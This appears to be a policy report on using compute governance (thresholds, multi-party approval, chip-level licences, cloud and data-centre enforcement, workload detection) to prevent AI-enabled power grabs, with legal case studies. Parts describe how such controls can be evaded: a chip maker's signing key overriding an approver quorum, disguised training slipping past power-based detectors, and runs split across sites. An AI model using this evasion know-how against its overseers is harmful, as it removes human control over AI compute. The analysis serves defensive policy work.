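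The EU threshold does little to regulate changes to existing models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The four-hour job described above used about five millionths of the original training compute.

Besides training runs above 10^26 operations, President Biden's revoked order covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s, which at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The cluster rule applied whatever a cluster was being used for, so it might have revealed large inference fleets too. But the 35,000-chip cluster in the example would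 have been too small to report, even though it could run 7,000 copies on the cautious estimate.

Ansari finds that the EU, American and British thresholds all leave out inference. This matters even if the only concern is how capable a model is, because developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each problem or try it many times. In Ansari's example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24, which is well below the EU threshold.

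### Why a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Leading training runs have doubled in size about every six months, according to Ansari, so more and more models exceed any given threshold. Belfield therefore wants the threshold to rise over time and cover only a few systems. But better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that once took more compute than the threshold can later be matched by one that takes less. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering such models.

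Estimates of the improvement vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that put the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given capability at around three- or fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Its 60-fold figure is a weighted average across those levels, and the median is sixteenfold.

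If a capability takes C operations now and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes

C × g^(−t).

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^27 operations today and a threshold of 10^26.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 25 months |
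| 10-fold | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 7 months |

Legislatures can easily take more than a year to amend a law, so if Ho's best guess is right, the number could be out of date before they finish.

The evidence behind these rates is poor, as Ho acknowledges. Developers often keep their training compute secret, some estimates rest on a handful of models, and developers can tune models to do well on the tests. But the most recent news doesn't suggest a slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used data from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to examine how well 13 OpenAI models predict text. The models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of that, so it isn't a direct measure of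 efficiency. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

Regulators can keep a threshold current if they are allowed to change it quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends giving them this power and cites the AI Act, which lets the European Commission revise its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. But a government planning a power grab could then raise the threshold just before starting its own run. It would be safer to let regulators lower the threshold on their own but require the approvers' consent to raise it.

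A rule could also set its threshold by a company's revenue or spending instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses such thresholds, which are easy to administer and don't depend on how a developer divides its work between training and inference. But a revenue threshold would miss a military project, which has no customers, and a spending threshold would miss a secret one unless the approvers could see the classified budget.

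Developers can also spread a training run over several smaller sites, which weakens any rule based only on the size of a single cluster.

### The largest clusters and total use

Supporters of approval rules can reply that a plotter needs better AI than everyone else has. Better algorithms that let a small developer match last year's best model can also help the owners of the largest clusters get further ahead. On this view, the threshold should rise over time to keep covering the systems that could give someone a decisive lead.

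There is some evidence for this. Ho describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at larger scale, small clusters benefit less from them. But these runs were tiny, and Ho is wary of extending the result to runs millions of times larger. Some shortcuts also require someone else to do a large run first. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the answers of a bigger one.

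Finding better algorithms also takes compute, so limits on compute might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in open models. The result was discouraging, since researchers could have developed about half of them even under a cap of eight H100s.

The reply is also weaker for capabilities that don't depend on a lead over other AI systems. A system good enough to break into an army's communications remains dangerous after better ones appear, unless the army has used the better ones to improve its defences. If the threshold rose with the largest runs, it would stop covering such a system. Lowering it over time to keep such systems covered would apply the consent requirement to more and more ordinary developers.

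For inference, the more promising answer is to count all of an organisation's chip use, so that a developer couldn't escape the rule by splitting a job into pieces or calling it inference. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and describes a proposal for them to issue warnings as a customer's total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. One provider's records don't show what the customer rents from another or runs on its own machines, so someone would have to combine records from all these sources.

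A limit on total use would need a very different threshold from a limit on training runs. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have passed 10^26 operations in less than two days. With a limit at that level, the company would need permission all the time, and the approvers would in effect be licensing the organisation instead of a run. They would have to judge its leaders, its record and its rules for who may use the models.

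The limit could be set as a share of the world's AI compute, so that it would rise automatically as the world added chips. Stanford HAI estimates the total at 17.1 million H100s, so a 1 per cent limit would be about 171,000. By the figures above, that would cover a fleet big enough to do the work of the federal civil service. It would still miss a thousand hackers on 5,000 chips, unless they worked for an organisation that was already over the limit.

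Counting total use would also miss a four-hour alteration, because a large developer uses millions of chip-hours every day. To catch it, the rules would have to require consent for the model itself. Barnett mentions checking that chips run only approved models. If the approvers signed a hash of the finished weights, even the smallest change would require new signatures. They would still need a way to find out whether the version they signed already had a hidden loyalty.

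## Whether approval can be enforced on chips, in clouds and in data centres

An approver's refusal stops a computing run only if a person or a machine enforces it. Cloud providers can make consent a condition of using an account, chip makers can build the condition into their chips, and inspectors can make a data centre's power supply depend on it. Cloud providers could do this soonest, but a plotter who owns a data centre doesn't need a cloud account. Locks on the chips would restrain that plotter too, but they are years away.

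### Accounts and administrators in the cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates account suspension "highly feasible" as a way to enforce AI rules, because cloud providers routinely cut off customers who don't pay or who break the rules.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and its partners had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it hadn't looked at the unit's data and had relied on its own business records and the newspaper's reporting. By the time Microsoft acted, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere and was planning to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could quickly cut off services even to part of a state's armed forces once it decided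 to. But it needed journalists to find out what the unit was doing, and the unit could move to another provider.

Identity checks would make it harder to rent a large cluster through a front company. Cloud providers already hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check the few customers who want enough chips to train a leading model as thoroughly as banks check risky clients, including by finding out who ultimately owns the company. But a defence ministry or the head of an AI company could rent chips openly and pass every check.

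Providers also have to guard against their own staff. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the software that assigns jobs to the company's machines, checks where a program came from before it can run. For sensitive services, a second engineer must have reviewed the code. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but the override leaves a record. Amazon offers something closer to a quorum. Since June 2025, its customers have been able to require approval from several named people before anyone opens certain protected backups.

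Approval of AI runs could work in a similar way. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, would hold back any job above the threshold until it had checked the required signatures. This is fairly ordinary software, but the provider's administrators can change it. If two of them can edit the scheduler, they can bypass a rule that requires four of five signatures. If the provider also develops AI, as Google does, the administrators answer to the same chief executive as the engineers who want the run. The rule would be stronger if any change to the scheduler also needed an outsider's consent.

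### Licences and off-switches on the chip

An operating licence builds the approval requirement into the chip, so the requirement would apply in a developer's own data centre as well as a rented one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this "offline licensing".

James Petrie has produced the most detailed design for the switch itself, which Ansari describes in an April 2026 review. In his design, thousands of small security circuits sit all over the chip, and each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs.

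1. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence that includes this number.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the factory has built into its permanent memory.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to its usage allowance, which falls as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the logic it controls, and the chip stops working properly.

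The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 would be enough once designers had added protection against physical attacks, but even ten times as many would be only 5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

Petrie's circuits check a single issuer's signature. They could enforce a quorum if they had extra logic to count several signatures, or if the approvers used a threshold signature.

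A gentler version would slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence ran out. Ansari notes the resemblance to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already have. Slowing the chips would protect owners from a sudden shutdown, but 100,000 H100s at 1 per cent would still have the computing power of 1,000. By the cautious estimate used earlier, that is enough to run about 200 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

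### A sealed supervising processor

Petrie and colleagues call their sealed security processor FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. If someone tries to open its enclosure, the processor erases the secret keys inside. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses on it.

Besides checking licences, the supervising processor can keep signed records of what the chip has done and combine them with records from thousands of other chips. A developer could then prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the model. If the records accounted for all the chips' time, the developer could also prove that it had not carried out a large undeclared run.

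Control over where a model runs is probably the most useful feature against a power grab. The processor could encrypt a model's weights before they left the chip, so that only specified chips could decrypt them, and only with certain safeguards in place. A president who wanted to move the model to a secret military cluster would need the approvers to add that cluster's chips to the approved list. This control would cover inference as well as training, but it wouldn't help with models whose weights are already on ordinary chips.

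Whoever sets up the system chooses who holds the keys. Petrie and colleagues say the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes FlexHEG as still conceptual. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the supervision would slow the chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed circuits, but one flaw in the supervising processor would defeat the whole system.

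### One signing key can undo the quorum

A chip-level rule requiring several people's signatures can be much weaker than it looks, because software counts the signatures and someone other than the signers may control that software. When an H100 starts up, it uses keys fused into the chip at the factory to check that its firmware carries a valid signature. This protects the owner against tampered firmware, but anyone who can use the chip maker's private signing key can sign new firmware that changes the rule.

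If a chip's firmware requires signatures from four of five approvers, a plotter who can't persuade enough of them could instead get the chip maker to sign a new version that requires none. When the owner installs that version, the chip accepts it as genuine. The plotter doesn't have to forge an approver's signature or open a chip, and the approvers may not know it has happened.

In the earlier example, the plotter had a 3 per cent chance of getting four signatures out of five. If the chip maker is as likely to give in as a single approver, at 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of the two routes works is

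1 − (0.97 × 0.70),

or about 32 per cent. The quorum then protects little better than a single approver would.

Governments have tried to obtain such signatures before. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to create and sign a version of the iPhone's software that would make it easier for the FBI to guess a dead attacker's passcode. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could force Apple to sign. Signing keys can also be stolen. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in 2022 leaked two of its certificates for signing software, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

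The remedy is to require a quorum for the firmware as well. The code that checks the firmware at start-up would have to be in memory that nobody can rewrite and require the approvers' signatures as well as the manufacturer's. The rule proposed by Petrie and Aarne, that more important updates need more signatures, is only as strong as this first check. With permanent keys, approvers who lost theirs might be impossible to replace without replacing the chip. An urgent security fix would also have to wait for the approvers.

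The manufacturer could still hide a weakness in the next generation of chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be public and the supply chain monitored by everyone who relies on it.

### Physical attacks

Someone who has the chips can attack the locks directly. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies avoiding a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialised laboratories. A state could probably defeat the lock on one chip, but defeating thousands of locks one at a time would be impractical. Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture more dangerous, because it would affect a whole production run.

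Ansari concludes that the locks don't need to be unbreakable. It could be enough for any tampering to leave evidence, as with international nuclear inspections. This is reasonable for a treaty, because the other states can respond to the evidence, but it is less reassuring in a coup, when the people who would normally act on it may already have lost their jobs.

### Inspectors and the power supply

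Inspectors could enforce a rule without new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and set up cameras to make sure no one removed any.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven use on-site inspectors, but only four require an authority's approval before training. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors have continuous access to the chips, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remain, the operator switches the machines off and the inspectors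 check that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator can cut power to every chip in the building from a single point.

Several parties could share control of a cluster's power supply with ordinary padlocks. American safety rules require a similar practice when a group repairs a machine. Each worker puts a personal lock on the power switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until all the locks are off. Approvers could lock a new cluster's main breakers until they had agreed to its first use. But every approver would have to agree, and the locks would control the whole cluster rather than a single run, so this method would be a bad fit for a site that also served hospitals and banks.

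Physical control also depends on who has the most force at the site. A company can turn inspectors away at the gate, and a ruler with soldiers can cut off the padlocks. The inspectors would then mainly serve to give everyone else an early warning.

They can give that warning only about sites they know of. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a public search for large data centres located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Researchers could trace most chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The thousand AI hackers in the previous section needed at most 5,000 H100s, so satellite images might miss a site that ran them.

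### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a four-step scale:

- **Currently deployable:** production systems or functional prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering, but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
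- **Speculative:** the idea has no clear path to implementation.

| Mechanism | Who can stop the run | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | The cloud provider | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors, if the operator or the state backs them | Currently deployable |
| Expiring licence checked by the chip | Whoever issues the licences | Requires R&D |
| Off-switch circuits | Whoever issues the licences | Requires R&D |
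| FlexHEG | Whoever sets the rules on the supervising processor | Requires R&D |
| Multi-party approval of training runs | Enough approvers to prevent a quorum | Speculative |

Multi-party approval is speculative partly because it depends on most of the other mechanisms working first. Ansari sees its main use in a treaty between states and gives it the lowest of three scores for suitability to domestic regulation. But Ansari's domestic scenario assumes that the regulator has legal authority over the companies and uses it properly, whereas a rule against power grabs is meant for situations in which the regulator lacks that authority or doesn't use it properly.

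Ansari found no prototype for AI training, and none seems to have appeared since. The nearest recent design is for robots. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces (2026)* describes how a robot could block new software until it had valid signatures from, for example, its manufacturer, its owner and a regulator. The robot's computer checks that each signature is valid and that there are enough of them. A chip would need the same logic, but the robot's check runs on one machine and only at installation. A training run would need thousands of chips to enforce the same decision for months.

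Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls on chips, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. Counting from April 2026, this would happen between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari thinks governments could lose their leverage over chip makers as early as 2032 or keep it until about 2036.

The second stage may take less than the estimated four years. If world computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would make up 30 per cent of capacity after one year and 9 per cent after two. But those old chips would still have about ten times the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a plotter would have strong reason to keep them.

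Adding locks to installed chips would help with this problem. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a set of quicker measures, including recomputing a data centre's outputs to check them, might take about a year. These measures would detect or hinder forbidden training but wouldn't give approvers a vote.

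### Finding out what a run is

A lock that requires approval is of little use if the developer can get approval for one job and run another. The simplest check uses a cloud provider's billing records. A customer with 20,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on those chips without seeing the customer's code.

Providers can use workload classifiers, which look for patterns in measurements such as power use and network traffic, to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy at identifying AI training when the customer isn't trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues report the same figure but describe the task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They warn that the researchers had produced most of the test data themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and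 that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, and 100 of them are undeclared training. A classifier that identifies both kinds of job correctly 95 per cent of the time would catch 95 of the 100, but would also flag 495 legitimate jobs. About five out of six alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm led to a few questions, but not if it automatically stopped the job.

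Several studies in 2026 tested what happens when the operator tries to hide training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature and memory use. Its classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised work. The classifier also needs accurate readings, which an owner who controls the software could falsify unless the hardware protected them.

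A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used measurements of the electric current flowing to the chip to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. A version prepared for attempts at evasion detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises tested.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that is closer to what an approver needs. It learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it doesn't need examples of every possible disguise. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the test used one chip and a very small model. If the operator had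 secretly trained a model while the inspectors were recording the declared work, the monitor could miss later training and give no sign that anything was wrong.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for that rhythm in simulated data. Their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five minutes of readings. Runs using the best disguise they tested often escaped detection in five minutes of readings, but the method found at least 87 per cent of them over a day. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result. No one has yet shown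 that the method works in a real data centre.

These results are encouraging for a rule about large training runs. They help less against a power grab that uses a finished model, because the detectors treat inference as permitted work.

### Accounts and audits

An auditor with access to a company's records could learn more than a sensor can measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a four-step scheme that uses such audits to verify that AI companies have slowed down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

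1. The company logs all its computing work, with the number of chip-hours, the user and, where relevant, the model and data.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, estimates how much capacity was idle, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories such as serving customers and capabilities research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen.
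4. An independent auditor checks the report.

The random sample would be good at revealing large projects. If a project accounts for a share s of the compute being sampled, the chance that it appears at least once among 30 draws is

1 − (1 − s)^30.

The chance is 96 per cent for a project with a tenth of the compute, 26 per cent for one with a hundredth and 3 per cent for one with a thousandth. Over a year of fortnightly reports, the chance for the smallest project would rise to 54 per cent, but a coup could be over long before the year ends.

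Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme isn't robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, it would be about 100,000 H100s for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The 1.2 × 10^26-operation training run in the previous section needed only 35,000 for 100 days.

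The categories would also need to change, because a plotter's use of a finished model might count as serving customers, which this scheme encourages. The logs would show which account used the model and how much, so approvers could notice a sudden increase in one ministry's use. But the logs would leave out the conversations of customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them, and a ministry that handled secrets would probably insist on such a contract.

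### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. It would require some tracking of where chips are, but not of what they do. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the draft allows tracking by inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip. Under the strictest option, a chip would have to signal its location when it came online.

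A signal of a chip's location can be hard to fake because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

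By early November the bill was one of three on chips that Congress might add to its annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the renewed interest to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to add three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably among them, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

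A location rule would not stop a domestic power grab, since a plotter's chips in Virginia would correctly register as being in Virginia. It would, though, get chip makers used to building in a check that the owner can't easily switch off. According to Newsroom America, Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify that licence before a chip could connect. This would be much closer to the operating licences described above. But if a single federal agency issued the licences, the president could gain a way to shut down everyone else's chips, so how many independent parties had to sign each licence would matter as much as requiring one.

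## Whether the people with a veto would refuse, and whether they could be overruled

A lock on a chip only carries out what the approvers decide, so it can't prevent a power grab if they give in or if someone can force them to sign. Nobody has yet held a formal veto over a large AI run, so there is no direct evidence of how approvers would behave. The nearest evidence comes from companies and employees who objected to what a government was doing with their technology.

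### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Reporting by journalists prompted Microsoft to withdraw services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit mentioned earlier. In May 2025 Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian published its report on the phone calls the unit had stored. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

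Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had confirmed parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and in August some protesters occupied Smith's office. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests. The group behind the sit-in noted, in a statement republished by Techyes, that Microsoft acted less than a month later. The reporting probably mattered more because it supplied the evidence, but the protests made the story harder to ignore.

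The refusal came late, 50 days after the article, and the unit had apparently moved its recordings within days, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It was also narrow, as Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with other products. Refusing was fairly easy because Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance, the customer was foreign, and no government is known to have tried to make the company continue.

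### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test, because the customer was the company's own government. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, which are largely undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The military's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

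Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, so it knew little about how the military used Claude. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It based its objection on what it knew about the model. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It refused both uses in advance, rather than refusing a particular operation.

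On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Hegseth added that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

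Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

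More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

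On 8 April, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington left the designation under the second law in force, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In the reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

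Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, over the third judge's dissent. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Lin had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the government's motive.

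The dispute is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon had said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

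The case shows that a company can refuse its own government under a severe threat. But the refusal didn't stop the military from using AI for the disputed purposes, because the military could buy from other developers, as one would expect with several suppliers at the same stage. A refusal would be more effective under a 4-of-5 rule, where two refusals are enough to block a run.

### Google's dismissed protesters

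Employees who object usually have less power than their company. In April 2024, Google workers occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. The protesters knew from press reports that the defence ministry was a customer, but they couldn't see what it was running. Google said the contract wasn't aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence.

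Police arrested nine of the protesters that evening, and the contract continued. Google fired 28 employees the next day and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all.

The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that the contract barred Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel broke their terms of service. If that is right, the companies gave up their veto when they signed in 2021. A government that expects objections can try to rule them out in the contract.

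Google's staff had been more successful in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. But the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. The later Maven software, made by Palantir, included Claude until the Pentagon removed it in the dispute with Anthropic.

### What a government can order a company to do

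The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have come to use it as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. The Jerusalem Post reported that Trump invoked it in June 2026 for munitions and supply chains (*Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

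Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government can move its own orders to the front of a company's queue, which it does regularly. The government can also make a company accept a contract, or can itself allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president chooses. It has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so the limits of that power are uncertain.

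Suppose a president wanted to start a large run without the approvers' consent. The queue-jumping power might be enough to get the chips, since cloud providers already rent them out. It is more doubtful whether the president could use it to make a provider skip the approval check. The government would argue that it wanted the same service on different terms, and the company would argue that it had never sold a service without the check. Rozenshtein considers a similar argument about Claude's contract terms unsettled, but thinks the law's broad wording arguably favours the government.

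An order for a chip maker to write firmware that ignored the approvers would have a weaker legal basis, because it would demand a new product. Rozenshtein makes this point about forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude, which he compares to the FBI's attempts to make Apple unlock iPhones. A judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist government controls on chips as Apple resisted the FBI.

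Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Defense Production Act risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The act also protects companies from claims for damages if they obey. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for help. He adds that the government may not need to win in court, because a credible threat can be enough. By the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

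The Defense Production Act was due to expire after September 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to 150 million dollars under the act on 8 October. That money comes from the part of the act that subsidises production, so the announcement doesn't show that the powers to compel companies are still in force.

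Other laws also give the president emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, which could stop a company from working with a foreign approver. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can take over wire communications during a war or a threat of war, though it is unclear whether that power could extend to data centres. The law on military conscription lets the president seize a factory that refuses certain military orders. Congress could limit these powers by stating in an approval law that no emergency order can replace an approver's signature.

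### How quickly courts act

An American court can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, but three large disputes took longer.

| Government action | First ruling against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, April 1952 | After 21 days | An appeals court suspended the ruling a day later; the Supreme Court ended the seizure after 55 days |
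| President Trump's emergency tariffs, from February 2025 | After nearly four months | An appeals court suspended the ruling a day later; the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs after about a year |
| The measures against Anthropic, February 2026 | After 27 days | A second court upheld a related designation; the dispute is still open after nine months |

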